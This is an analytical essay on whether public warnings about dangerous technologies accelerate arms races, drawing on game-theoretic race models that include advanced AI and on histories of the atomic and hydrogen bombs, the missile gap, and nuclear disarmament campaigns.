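A public warning often reveals how far the technology has advanced, and sometimes who is ahead. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, model how such information affects a race between two states. Each state starts with some capability and decides how much of it to give up for safety. The winner then deploys the technology, and if it fails, the disaster harms both states equally.

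The results depend on how reliably a small lead produces victory. When luck matters a great deal, a state gains little by cutting corners, so it stays careful. It is more tempted to cut corners when small leads decide the outcome, or when enmity is greater, meaning that a rival's victory would be worse for it.

Learning about the rival can either calm or inflame the race. States that turn out to be far apart compete less, while states that turn out to be close take much greater risks. In the extreme case where the better performer always wins, and with enmity at 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, a leader that is ahead by 0.45 accepts a 50% chance that its technology will cause a disaster. A leader that is ahead by only 0.09 accepts a 90% chance. (Capability here has the same units as safety.)

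On average across many possible pairs of rivals, openness is more dangerous than secrecy only in highly decisive races. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a related version of the analysis, presents this as a correction to an earlier model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, in which openness was more dangerous. By this reasoning, a warning that a rival has nearly succeeded is most likely to make a state reckless, while one given early in the research, when nobody knows which approach will work, should do less harm.

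Emery-Xu and colleagues also find that the prospect of a worse disaster does not make states less careful and may make them more careful. Severity matters in their model because states choose how much risk to take, whereas in Tan's basic comparison the probability of disaster is the same whoever deploys. But even a state that greatly fears the disaster gives up some safety when its rival cares less about it.

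None of this directly shows whether a warning raises spending. Emery-Xu and colleagues treat budgets and the decision to enter the race as given. They acknowledge that a state free to choose might stay out, as most states have done with nuclear weapons.

### When the danger depends on who builds

The disaster term cancels exactly only if two conditions hold. The disaster must harm a state equally whether or not it took part, and the state's own decision must not change the probability of disaster. Tan's result that D has no effect on deployment depends on both conditions. Dziuda's explanation of why a firm would race at an expected loss depends mainly on the first, because a firm that could escape the catastrophe by leaving the market would have a reason to leave. Emery-Xu and colleagues assume the first condition but not the second, since the risk in their model depends on how careful the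 winner was.

Suppose a second builder raises the probability of disaster by q. If Norvia's neighbour is building, joining adds qD to Norvia's expected loss but avoids the loss L from being left behind, so the danger deters Norvia only if qD exceeds L. If each project has an independent 20% chance of causing a disaster, two projects together have a 36% chance, so the second adds 16 percentage points. With D = 100, joining adds 16 to Norvia's expected loss. Norvia therefore stays out if L is 10 but builds if L is 25.

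The LessWrong essay assumes that only the winner's AI matters, which makes q zero. In a comment, its author accepts that if the loser's AI could also cause the disaster and the risk is high, pausing could become the best choice whatever the other side does.

Additional risk from the loser doesn't always make a race safer, though. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the race becomes more dangerous when the loser's precautions, and not only the winner's, affect the risk. Each state gets less of the benefit of its own care, so it takes less care. The extra risk might deter a state from entering the race, but in their model both states are already in it.

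The disaster may also do more harm to the builder than to other states. Suppose a state with its own programme loses 100 in an accident and a bystander loses only 40. At p = 20%, Norvia expects to lose 20 if it builds alongside its neighbour. If it stays out, it expects to lose 18 (8 from the accident and 10 from being left behind), so it does not build. Germ weapons that infect the army using them, as Japan's did in Zhejiang, are closer to this case than to a disaster that harms everyone equally.

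Tan draws a similar contrast with nuclear deterrence. A state that refrains from a first strike avoids retaliation, so the more destructive a war would be, the less willing the state is to attack. This explains why states hold back from using the bomb, but a state that wants to be able to retaliate still has to build one.

The danger can also encourage a state to build if it thinks it is more careful than its rival. Tan calls this extra incentive a "saviour premium", equal to D times the difference between the two systems' probabilities of being safe. In the earlier example, suppose a state thinks its own system is 80% likely to be safe and its rival's only 70%. The premium is 10, which covers the cost of deployment, so the state would deploy for a prize of any size. If D doubles, so does the premium. Both states can believe they are the safer one, although at most one can be right.

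A warning can therefore hasten a race even if it doesn't change what the winner stands to gain. The effect depends on what scientists say causes the danger. If they say that nobody knows how to make the technology safe, a government has less reason to trust itself over its rival, and so less reason to race. If they say that a careless builder could destroy everyone, each government can agree and conclude that it should build first because it trusts itself to be more careful than its rival.

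## Fear that a rival will be first: the atomic bomb, the hydrogen bomb and the missile gap

The physicists who urged the United States to study an atomic bomb in 1939 knew it would be a terrible weapon, but they trusted President Roosevelt with it more than they trusted Hitler. Leo Szilard had kept the chain reaction secret for six years, and after the war he opposed nuclear weapons for decades. But German scientists had been the first to split a heavy atom, and he feared they would also be the first to build a bomb. On 2 August 1939 he and Albert Einstein wrote to Roosevelt to warn him of this.

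Haydn Belfield's *Are you really in a race?* (2022) argues that Americans were mistaken to fear that Germany would build the atomic bomb first, and mistaken again in the late 1950s to fear falling behind in missiles. In both cases, well-meaning experts persuaded their own government to race when the rival wasn't racing. The fear had more basis when the United States decided to build the hydrogen bomb, between those two episodes.

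### A race against Germany

The letter was private and had no quick effect on spending. Roosevelt approved the atomic programme more than two years later, on 9 October 1941, and substantial funding came only after that. The programme, which became known as the Manhattan Project, cost 0.4% of American GDP in its peak year. By 1941 Europe had been at war for two years and Britain had begun work on its own bomb, so the letter can't be the whole explanation.

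The scientists' motive is clearer. Daniel Ellsberg, a nuclear war planner who later became a whistleblower, wrote that the prospect of even a temporary German monopoly on the bomb drove them until Germany surrendered. Belfield doubts that the United States would have made such an effort if so many scientists had not pressed for it and volunteered to work on it.

Germany had decided against a crash programme in June 1942. Belfield gives three reasons. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, and the physicists expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war. Other arms production needed the materials and workers. And Werner Heisenberg, the project's leading physicist, could not rule out that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere.

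Heisenberg's doubt was a warning about the technology itself, and if it had any influence, it lowered investment. It probably had little, because the other two reasons were enough. American physicists had a similar worry and continued their work. According to *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989), a history of the hydrogen bomb decision, early, very rough equations by the physicist Edward Teller suggested that a thermonuclear explosion might ignite light elements in the earth's crust. More realistic calculations at a meeting in Berkeley in the summer of 1942 dispelled that fear.

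By 1944, US intelligence had concluded that there was no German bomb. If Germany had been the only reason for the Manhattan Project, the work should have stopped then. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who had joined because he feared a Nazi bomb, was the only scientist to resign. *Not just Oppenheimer* (von Hippel, 2024) reports that Rotblat remembered General Leslie Groves, the project's director, telling a dinner group that the new purpose was to "subdue" the Soviet Union.

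Records from 1945 support Rotblat's memory that the Soviet Union had taken Germany's place as the rival. On 31 May, three weeks after Germany surrendered, James Byrnes, soon to be Secretary of State, told a committee on atomic policy that the United States should move as fast as possible to make sure it stayed ahead, while also trying to improve relations with Moscow. The others present generally agreed. In June a panel of four leading physicists, including J. Robert Oppenheimer, suggested a federal budget of a billion dollars a year for nuclear work.

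### What moved Stalin

Stalin started a nuclear weapons programme in 1943, based on intelligence about the American and British one. After the bombing of Hiroshima in August 1945, he reportedly told the programme's leaders, "The balance has been destroyed!" He gave the programme much the same priority that the Americans had given theirs when they feared a German bomb.

Spies prompted the first step, and the use of the bomb prompted the second. Neither followed a public warning. Hiroshima also removed any doubt that an atomic bomb worked. The Soviet case therefore fits the backfire view poorly, even though one state's programme clearly set off another's.

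Some scientists had warned of a nuclear arms race, but in secret and to Allied governments. In the summer of 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Roosevelt and Winston Churchill to prevent one through an international agreement. Roosevelt showed interest in approaching Stalin, but Churchill vetoed the idea and thought Bohr ought to be locked up. In June 1945 a group in Chicago under the physicist James Franck asked the government to demonstrate the bomb in a desert or on a barren island rather than drop it on a city without warning. The group predicted that without an international agreement, the race would begin in earnest no later than the morning after the first demonstration.

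Krepon, in *Winning and Losing the Nuclear Peace*, thinks the arms race would have happened whether the Americans demonstrated the bomb in a desert or dropped it on a city. Von Hippel puts more weight on the lesson Moscow drew from Hiroshima, a surprise attack that two of its allies had planned in secret. Both may be right, since Stalin already had a programme by 1945 but enlarged it greatly after the attack. The scientists' warnings can't have given him the idea of building a bomb, and they didn't hold back the American government either.

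### Seven quiet years for the hydrogen bomb

A hydrogen bomb, or thermonuclear bomb, gets its energy from fusing light atoms. Its designers called it the Super and expected it to be up to a thousand times as powerful as the bomb that destroyed Hiroshima. American physicists discussed it from early 1942 and knew from the start that only the amount of fuel would limit its power. The hydrogen bomb is a useful case because officials knew about the danger for years before they spent much on it.

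Officials who knew about the danger disagreed about how to respond. In December 1944 a government committee under the chemist Richard Tolman recommended developing the weapon after the war, partly because an enemy who had it could decide a war in a single day. Also in 1944, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, the two leading managers of wartime research, hoped the prospect of such a bomb would persuade Roosevelt to consider international control of atomic energy.

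Very little came of either idea. Teller later counted three senior physicists who had worked on the Super between 1947 and 1949, for a combined eleven months, with two or three helpers doing calculations. On 23 August 1949 Teller himself put the Super last on a list of subjects for a weapons meeting.

Six days later the Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb. An American plane picked up the debris over the North Pacific in September, and within weeks several officials and scientists were demanding a crash programme to build the Super. The main change was that the Soviet Union had caught up faster than much of Washington expected. The advocates had learned nothing new about how destructive the Super would be, and the technical problems that had held it back remained. The design was in serious trouble that December.

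Most of the advocates inferred the Soviet Union's progress with the Super from its progress with the atomic bomb. On 5 October Lewis Strauss, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission (the civilian agency that ran the US nuclear programme), proposed an effort as large as the one behind the first atomic bomb, if necessary. Five days later the physicists Ernest Lawrence and Luis Alvarez told Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy, that the Soviets might be ahead. Their evidence was weak. They pointed out that a leading Soviet physicist, Pyotr Kapitza, was an expert on light elements, and that a country unable to match America's stock of ordinary atomic bombs had every reason to try to build a bigger one. A week later McMahon warned the Commission that there was reason to fear the Soviets had given the Super top priority.

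He was partly right. According to the American Institute of Physics' *From Graduate Studies to Bomb Design*, Moscow had asked the physicist Igor Tamm in June 1948 to help study whether a hydrogen bomb was feasible. But the top priority then was an ordinary atomic bomb to counter the American one.

### A warning from inside the government

On 30 October, the General Advisory Committee (1949), a group of scientists chaired by Oppenheimer that advised the Commission, responded to the demand for a crash programme. All eight members present opposed an all-out effort. They wrote that a hydrogen bomb could not be confined to military targets and that its use would go much further than the atomic bomb towards exterminating civilians. Six of them wanted the United States to renounce it unconditionally. The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, called it "necessarily an evil thing considered in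 any light" but wanted to make the renunciation depend on a pledge by other nations.

The committee didn't want to shrink the nuclear arsenal. In the same report it asked for urgent studies of further plants to produce fissionable material and for more work on atomic weapons for the battlefield. If the committee had won the argument, the government might have spent just as much on other bombs.

The report could also have made the Super more attractive, as the Geneva Protocol is supposed to have made germ weapons attractive to Ishii. In it, eight well-informed people expressed alarm at the weapon and gave it a better than even chance of working within five years. But the campaign for the bomb was under way before they wrote, and in the papers that followed, officials dismissed the moral case rather than drawing encouragement from it. McMahon told President Truman that he saw no moral difference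 between one Super that scorched a thousand square miles and 143 ordinary bombs that did the same. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's military leaders, wrote that military considerations "decisively outweigh" social, psychological and moral objections, and that it would be "intolerable" for the Soviet Union to have the bomb and the United States not to.

In terms of Norvia's game, the scientists were mostly talking about D, the harm of the disaster, and the Joint Chiefs about L, the loss from being left behind. An exchange between two commissioners shows how hard it was to answer an argument about L with one about D. Strauss asked Henry Smyth, a physicist who opposed the bomb, whether the Soviets could build a Super and whether they might try. Smyth wrote "yes" to both. Strauss then asked whether the United States could safely do without one. "I don't know," Smyth replied, and asked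 in turn whether it could safely live with the international situation it had helped to create.

The committee's warning slowed the push for the hydrogen bomb for a few weeks. Teller complained that it had dampened enthusiasm at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, and on 9 November the commissioners opposed the bomb three to two. Galison and Bernstein think opposition peaked in December.

### The secret gets out

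The argument had been secret until a senator accidentally mentioned the Super on television. The *Washington Post* put the story on its front page on 18 November. Truman forbade government employees and scientific advisers to speak about it, which silenced most of the people who knew the case against the bomb.

The opponents disagreed about publicity. The General Advisory Committee wanted to declassify enough for a public statement. Hans Bethe, a physicist who had refused to join the project, held the backfire view, fearing that a public controversy would push the Soviets into a race. The leak came seventeen months after Moscow had commissioned Tamm's study, so it can't have started the Soviet work. It could still have sped that work up, but Galison and Bernstein's account concerns the American side and includes no Soviet document on this point.

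In the United States, publicity helped the hydrogen bomb's supporters. Several senators demanded the bomb in public, and the chemist Harold Urey warned that if the Soviets alone had it, they would probably tell the Americans to surrender. In a poll taken around the time of Truman's decision, 73% favoured building it and 18% were against, though about half of those asked also wanted to try for an agreement with the Soviet Union first. Krepon calls this sort of argument "dueling anxieties". Both camps used fear to persuade, one of the bomb itself and the other of being at a disadvantage without it.

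On 31 January 1950 three senior officials recommended going ahead with the hydrogen bomb, and Truman approved it in a seven-minute meeting. The Joint Chiefs had estimated that developing a single weapon to see whether it would work would cost $100 million to $200 million. Galison and Bernstein consider the decision virtually inevitable, given Truman's own inclinations, the pressure from Congress and the public, and his trust in Dean Acheson, the Secretary of State. Acheson had listened to Oppenheimer's case against it but couldn't see how anyone would persuade "a paranoid adversary" to disarm by example.

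### Would Moscow have held back too?

Oppenheimer had told Alvarez over lunch on 29 October that the Soviets would build the bomb if, and only if, the United States did. Andrei Sakharov, who worked in Tamm's group and became a leading designer of Soviet hydrogen bombs, later disagreed. In a passage that EncycloSearch quotes, he wrote that American steps to renounce the weapon, even permanently, might have looked to the Soviets like "a clever feint".

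Sakharov's opinion carries weight because he had worked on the programme and had become a critic of the arms race by the time he gave it. But in 1949 he was a junior physicist with no part in Stalin's decisions, so his opinion is an informed guess about what Stalin would have thought.

It also weakens the committee majority's case more than Fermi and Rabi's. The majority wanted to set an example, which would work only if the rival believed it. Fermi and Rabi wanted a pledge binding both sides, in effect a ban on testing hydrogen bombs, and they thought it could work without inspectors. Nobody could be confident in a hydrogen bomb without exploding one, and other countries would very probably detect the explosion, as the Americans had just detected the Soviet atomic test. A Soviet government that thought the offer was a trick could have signed and continued its calculations, but it would have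 had to stop short of a test or risk getting caught.

The dispute was then about how much it would matter if the Soviets broke the pledge. Fermi and Rabi thought the United States had enough atomic bombs to retaliate. Supporters of the Super thought that giving it up would at best make the country a second-class power, according to *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* by Herbert York, a physicist who had directed a weapons laboratory. York judged that the committee had been basically correct.

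Truman never put the pledge to Stalin, and the later tests can be read in two ways. The United States set off its first large thermonuclear explosion in November 1952. The Soviet Union tested a 400-kiloton design on 12 August 1953, according to sakharov.space, but the American Institute of Physics' *The Hydrogen Bomb* dates the first full-fledged Soviet hydrogen bomb to 1955. This could mean that the Americans had time to wait and see, or that the Soviet Union was close behind and would have built the bomb regardless.

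### The bomber gap and the missile gap

Between 1954 and 1957, US intelligence believed that the Soviet Union had hundreds of long-range bombers or would have them soon. Belfield reports that the Soviet Union had only 30 M-4 bombers in 1956 and never built more than 93. The American fleet grew to over 2,500 in the same years. Belfield treats this growth as a response to the supposed gap, but the United States didn't need 2,500 bombers to match a few hundred, so the growth must have had other causes as well.

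In August 1957 the Soviet Union successfully tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which can carry a nuclear warhead to another continent, and in October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. In November an expert panel warned President Eisenhower, in the secret Gaither Report, that a missile gap was opening. If the gap was real, a Soviet first strike might destroy most American bombers on the ground. Ellsberg was then at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the US Air Force. He and another young colleague didn't join its generous pension scheme because they doubted they would live to collect it.

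According to Ellsberg, the Air Force and CIA forecast in the summer of 1958 that the Soviets would have several hundred ICBMs by 1960 or 1961 and thousands later in the decade. The CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) records lower but still high figures from 1960. The table compares these with the September 1961 estimate, printed in the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961).

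| Soviet ICBMs ready on launchers | 1961 | Mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
| CIA, forecast of 1960 | 150 | 400 |
| Army and Navy, forecast of 1960 | 50 | 200 |
| Air Force, forecast of 1960 | 200 | 700 |
| Joint estimate, September 1961 | 10–25 | 75–125 |
| Air Force dissent, September 1961 | about 50 | about 250 |

If the joint estimate was right, the CIA's forecast for 1961 had been between six and fifteen times too high.

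Ellsberg later wrote that the Soviets had "exactly four" ICBMs at the time, all at Plesetsk in northern Russia, against about forty American ones. The September estimate doesn't contain the figure of four. It allowed that the Soviets might be able to fire only a token salvo from a few launchers, at the Tyuratam test range and perhaps at Plesetsk, but it still gave a range of ten to 25. With about forty American missiles, that range puts the American lead between 1.6 to one and four to one, well below the ten to one that Ellsberg's figures imply.

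Belfield dates the figure of four to an estimate of 7 June 1961, which can't be right either. In September, analysts sharply lowered the estimate of that date, the CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961). If they had counted four missiles in June, the September figure of ten or more would have been an increase.

Ellsberg was still right about the main point, that the United States was ahead. But the analysts explained the Soviet lag differently from Belfield, who claims that the Soviets "decided against an ICBM build-up" in 1958. The analysts believed that Moscow had chosen to deploy only a few of its first missiles, which were too cumbersome, while it hurried to develop a better one, and that it still wanted several hundred ICBMs as soon as practicable. So the Soviet Union was behind in ICBMs but still competing, and it already had 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles,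 most of them within reach of Western Europe.

### Who raised the alarm

Public speech played a larger part in the missile gap than in the decision about the atomic bomb, but much of it came from the Soviet Union, which owned the missiles. Its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". He was bluffing, much as bin Laden was in 2001 when he claimed to have nuclear weapons. The bluff helped persuade Americans that they had to catch up, without any need for warnings from people who wanted fewer missiles.

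American institutions had their own reasons to believe him. The Air Force, which operated the country's ICBMs, gave the highest forecasts, and the Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, gave the lowest. This doesn't prove that anyone distorted the numbers, but the Air Force was also the slowest to give up the high forecasts. The State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61* (1961) records that the Air Force dissented in September 1961 partly because it believed the Soviet Union's aggressive foreign policy indicated a substantial missile force. The Air Force was therefore using dangerous Soviet behaviour as evidence for the force that was supposed to explain why the Soviets were dangerous.

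Belfield adds that it is unclear whether John F. Kennedy believed in the missile gap or simply found it politically useful against the Republicans. Secrecy helped the idea persist because most people could not see the evidence against it.

It is harder to say how much the fear added to spending. The American ICBM programme had a failed test on 11 June 1957, nearly four months before Sputnik and five before the Gaither Report, so fear of a missile gap can only have enlarged or sped up a programme that was already under way.

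### Belfield's counterfactuals

Belfield suggests that the race against Germany brought the atomic bomb forward by perhaps a decade, and that the missile gap brought ICBMs forward by about five years. He offers both as plausible guesses.

A ten-year delay is somewhat plausible. A democracy at peace might well have refused to spend 0.4% of its GDP on an unproven weapon, and the Soviet programme, which began with intelligence about the American one, might also have started later. But fission was public knowledge by 1939, and Britain was working on a bomb too. Once any government had shown that a bomb could be built, the others would probably have hurried to build one. A ten-year delay would have required several governments to stay uninterested at the same time.

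Belfield's five-year figure for missiles looks weaker. It assumes that without the scare the United States would have waited until the Soviets began to build up their own force. But the Americans were already testing an ICBM before the scare began, so they would probably have built fewer missiles somewhat later, rather than building none for five years.

A commenter on the essay objected that Belfield was judging with hindsight. The commenter argued that nobody in 1939 could rule out a German bomb, and that a Nazi monopoly would have been so terrible that even a small chance of it might have justified the project. Belfield agrees that the scientists were arguably right to start, given what they knew. But he argues that better information in 1942 or 1957 would have been very valuable, and that people should look for it before they race.

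Another reader pointed out that two well-chosen cases don't establish a tendency to overestimate rivals. Belfield accepts this too and describes the essay as a cautionary tale. Some forecasts underestimated the rival. According to Krepon, Groves and Bush expected the Soviets to need around twenty years to build an atomic bomb, though most experts said four or five. Los Alamos had planned on a Soviet bomb in 1952. Underestimating the Soviets didn't keep spending low for long, because their surprise test in 1949 revived work on the hydrogen bomb.

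Correcting a mistake didn't bring spending down either. The Manhattan Project carried on after its managers knew that Germany had no bomb, and Belfield notes that the United States didn't slow its missile programme once it knew it was ahead. The Soviet Union then built the large force that Americans had feared. CIA historians later found, in *Soviet Strategic Force Development, 1960-72*, that analysts in the 1960s underestimated Soviet ICBM deployments by about as much as their predecessors had overestimated them. The analysts hadn't realised how much Soviet leaders would sacrifice to match or exceed American missile deployments.

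## How public alarm becomes military spending

The generals who forecast hundreds of Soviet missiles and the atomic scientists who campaigned after Hiroshima both tried to persuade people that the nation might not survive unless it acted. The generals wanted more American missiles, while the scientists wanted international control of the bomb. Despite the scientists' campaign, the United States went on to build thousands of bombs.

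Political scientists call this process securitization, a term that Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out in *Security* (1998). It begins when a speaker claims that something the audience values, usually the nation, faces a threat to its survival. The attempt succeeds only if the audience accepts the claim. The government can then take exceptional measures, such as secrecy, emergency powers or a very large budget, with less argument than usual.

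Someone who warns of a danger does not control which measures follow, because people can believe the warning and still choose a different remedy. For example, showing that a weapon could destroy the country gives people reasons to abolish it, to build defences against it, and to own more of it than anyone else.

### No secret, no defence

American atomic scientists became a political movement in October 1945, when the Truman administration backed the May-Johnson bill. The bill would have put all atomic energy under a commission of military officers and civilians and punished breaches of secrecy with up to ten years in prison (Garisto 2021, *December 1945*). Scientists from the wartime laboratories lobbied senators three times a week, and Truman withdrew his support before the end of November. A rival bill for civilian control became law in 1946.

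The movement also wanted international control of atomic weapons, and its slogan was "No secret; no defense; world control!" The argument was that other countries would learn to build the bomb and no defense could reliably stop it, so only an international authority could keep anyone safe. But someone who accepted the first two claims and doubted that the Soviet Union would ever agree to international control might reasonably conclude that the United States needed enough bombs to deter any attacker.

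The scientists' early appeals rested almost wholly on fear, Boyer (1998) writes in *Fallout*, a collection of essays on America's nuclear culture. The chemist Harold Urey opened a magazine article in January 1946 with "I write this to frighten you." A Chicago radio programme described the city after an atomic attack, closed off by troops and with its dead unburied. The office manager of the Atomic Scientists of Chicago advised one of the group's speakers to "scare them a little" and add some science along the way.

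*The Natural Business of a Scientist* (Drueding, 2004) describes the book *One World or None*, a collection of essays published in 1946, as the atomic scientists' greatest educational effort. A short film used the same title. That title presented world control and destruction as the only choices, but several states kept the bomb and none of them used it in war again.

From late summer 1946 the campaign also reached radio audiences through popular shows such as Bob Hope's. Melillo, in *How Einstein, Oppenheimer and Other Scientists Failed to Convince Americans*, describes announcements that told listeners to read the newspapers and form discussion groups. One said that listeners were sitting on a keg of dynamite, which was their ignorance about the atom. The scientists disagreed about the message and could not raise enough money for a pamphlet to accompany the broadcasts. Melillo thinks the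 campaign failed largely because it never told people what they could do to bring about international control. Wittner advises pairing a warning with a practical alternative, which the scientists had, but many listeners heard only the warning.

### How the Baruch Plan failed

At first, though, the alarm helped produce the kind of exceptional measure the scientists wanted. In March 1946 a State Department committee completed the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, which Oppenheimer had largely drafted. It proposed that a United Nations authority own the world's uranium mines and refineries and run every activity that could lead to a bomb. The authority would spread its plants among several countries so no state would hold them all if the arrangement collapsed. The United States would hand over its bombs in stages.

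*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) lists the growing public and official sense of danger among the reasons that a radical plan for international control of nuclear weapons got a serious hearing in the 1940s. According to the paper, nobody made comparable proposals for any other weapon in that decade. One of the plan's weaknesses was the hope that chemists could "denature" nuclear fuel so that nobody could use it in a bomb, which turned out to be impossible.

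Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier whom Congress trusted, to present an American plan to the United Nations. Baruch kept most of the report but added two conditions. States that broke the agreement would face certain punishment, which no member of the Security Council could veto. The process would also start with a survey of Soviet resources, before the United States gave up anything comparable.

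Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce, attacked both conditions. He argued that Moscow's only bargaining advantages were American ignorance of its uranium and its scientific progress, and that Washington was asking it to give up both before deciding whether to continue negotiating. He considered the quarrel over the veto pointless because if a state broke the treaty, the others could respond as they liked, including by declaring war.

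Baruch presented his plan on 14 June 1946. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a ban on atomic weapons instead, with all existing bombs to be destroyed within three months and inspection to be settled afterwards. The Americans wanted the Soviet Union to open itself to inspection before they disarmed. The Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* finds no sign that either side was willing to change its position in the next six months. On 31 December ten members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for Baruch's proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet Union then blocked the proposals with its veto in the Security Council.

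Stalin probably never intended to accept the Baruch Plan. According to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, he had launched a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945, two months before the American scientists organised. Cables from late 1946 show that he cared how his position looked. His foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, reported that the Americans were attacking the Soviet proposals for omitting international control, and Stalin approved a new clause on inspection. A Soviet diplomat privately told one of Baruch's aides that Moscow wanted to pursue its own policies without outside control. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb.

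The Americans weren't much more willing. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that by mid-1946 the administration had lost whatever hope it had of an agreement and was negotiating for propaganda. Many officials thought the atomic monopoly gave them diplomatic leverage and would last for years. General Groves compared Soviet industry to an oxcart and American industry to an automobile. The scientists had warned that the Soviets would have a bomb within a few years, but the people in charge mostly didn't believe them. The warning failed partly because it didn't frighten officials enough.

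### Did the scientists' fear build the arsenal?

In an essay first published in 1986, Boyer argued that the arms race and the anti-Soviet mood of the early Cold War "were rooted in the very terror" that the scientists had cultivated. In his account, Americans learned from the scientists that the bomb was terrible, and when relations with Moscow soured, most people decided that the safest course was to have more and bigger bombs than anyone else.

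His strongest evidence comes from Eugene Rabinowitch, who had been prominent in the campaign. In January 1951 he wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the campaign had left Americans "half-educated", because they understood the bomb's power but not that diplomacy offered the best way out. David Lilienthal, the first head of the Atomic Energy Commission, had warned in 1947 that fear was "an unreliable ally".

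Urey's career fits the argument. In November 1945 he rejected building more atomic bombs as a route to security and decided that only a world government could provide it. By the hydrogen bomb debate, he was warning of what would happen if only the Soviets had that weapon. He was still afraid, but world government was no longer a realistic prospect.

The polls are harder to reconcile with Boyer's claim. In September 1945, before the scientists had a national organisation, about 70% of Americans opposed sharing the secret of the bomb, and about 90% thought other countries would soon build one anyway. The following month, only 17% wanted the UN Security Council to control atomic bombs, though 67% favoured an agreement among the leading powers never to use them. Most of the public therefore accepted "no secret" but not world control. The campaign did not create these opinions, though it may have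 hardened them.

By October 1947, about 60% of those surveyed believed that the Soviet Union was making atomic bombs in quantity, though it had not yet tested one. Scientists had been telling the public for two years that there was no secret, which may well have led people to overestimate Soviet progress. But newspapers had also been reporting on Soviet atomic spies since February 1946, so the scientists were not solely responsible for the mistake.

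The size of the arsenal also raises doubts. Zaidi and Dafoe give these figures for American bombs:

| Date | American bombs |
|---|---|
| January 1946 | about 7 |
| 1947 | fewer than 20 |
| 1949 | more than 100 |
| 1959 | more than 10,000 |

The atomic stockpile was tiny when the fear campaign was at its height. A January 1946 military plan assumed that the air force could use 196 bombs, and Truman was visibly shocked in 1947 to learn how few there were. The public didn't know the number either, so it could hardly have demanded that the government raise it.

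The great majority of the bombs were built after the first Soviet test and the outbreak of war in Korea, when the scientists had already lost most of their influence. The officials who argued for the hydrogen bomb in 1949 wrote about the Soviet Union's progress, and Boyer counts Soviet policy among the reasons the scientists' movement collapsed. It is still possible, as Boyer could argue, that the fear had a delayed effect, because people who had learned to dread the bomb in 1946 were more willing to pay for a bigger one in 1950.

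The Soviet Union's crash nuclear programme under Stalin shows that a state could invest on this scale without a public fear campaign, but it doesn't show how the United States would have behaved without one. Boyer is probably right that the scientists' fear ended up helping the advocates of nuclear superiority, but he goes too far in tracing the arms race to that fear.

Public fear of the bomb helped advocates of military spending partly because Americans remained afraid but heard less from the scientists who wanted to give the bomb up. Many of these scientists were exhausted by 1947 and drifted out of politics. Others went back to government laboratories. In an account quoted by the Los Alamos Study Group, Groves jokes that their feet had begun to itch because the work was too exciting to leave, though according to the same account only a minority were really free to choose. Drueding describes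 how accusations of communist sympathies disrupted the careers of those who stayed active, and how money and political trouble had nearly shut the movement down by 1950.

### When the same fear restrained governments

Wittner sees the late 1940s as the first of three waves of protest, and in *Disarmament movement lessons from yesteryear* (2009) he calls such campaigns "surprisingly effective". For this first wave, as for the nuclear taboo, the evidence concerns use of the bomb more than investment in it. Zaidi and Dafoe note that American officials avoided one proposed alternative to international control partly because it implied preventive war, which the public disliked. A 1948 policy on atomic warfare was vague about first use for a similar reason, but production of the bomb continued.

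In the 1950s, fear of radioactive fallout turned many Americans against weapons testing and helped bring about the 1963 test ban treaty. Robey (2017) argues in *The Atomic American* that citizens used what they had learned about nuclear science to resist the Cold War state.

Boyer calls the direction fear takes "wholly unpredictable", but the fallout case suggests that it depends partly on where people think the danger comes from. More bombs might seem a sensible response to the threat of a Soviet attack, but they would not protect people from strontium-90 that their own country's tests had helped put in milk.

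Alarm can also lead to spending outside the military budget. Robey describes Paul Pazery of Valley Forge, Pennsylvania, who spent four years and nearly $4,000 (about $33,000 in 2016 money) building two fallout shelters for his family. Officials presented survival as a citizen's duty, but many citizens replied that protecting them was the government's job.

### The service that advertised gas

A military service can also lose control of an alarm that it raised to get money. After the First World War, the US Army's Chemical Warfare Service had to persuade Congress to keep it in peacetime. Its supporters, including American chemical firms that wanted tariffs against German competitors, described gas as a decisive weapon of future wars and a threat to whole cities. The service survived, and in 1926 its allies helped block Senate approval of the Geneva Protocol.

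The political scientist Richard Price argues in *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997) that these exaggerations helped to discredit gas. People who heard that it could wipe out cities came to see it as different from other weapons and worse than them. In 1937 President Roosevelt vetoed a bill to give the service a grander name, and said he hoped the country could one day abolish the service.

The service's budget remained small for most of the period between the wars. Stigma may have been one reason, but Congress also kept the whole army short of money, and many officers disliked gas on practical grounds. Still, the campaign seems to have kept the service alive without winning it the large programme that its predictions would have justified.

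### The freeze and the missile shield

In 1980 Randall Forsberg, a defence researcher, launched a campaign for a nuclear freeze, an agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Wittner reports in *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact* that most Americans supported the freeze and that the Democratic Party included it in its presidential platform.

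On 23 March 1983 President Reagan proposed the Strategic Defense Initiative, soon known as Star Wars, to develop a shield against nuclear missiles. Boyer thinks the speech undercut the campaign for a nuclear freeze. Reagan agreed with the campaigners that nuclear missiles were terrifying but offered a different remedy. A freeze would have limited spending on weapons but needed Soviet consent, whereas the research would cost billions of dollars and could begin without that consent.

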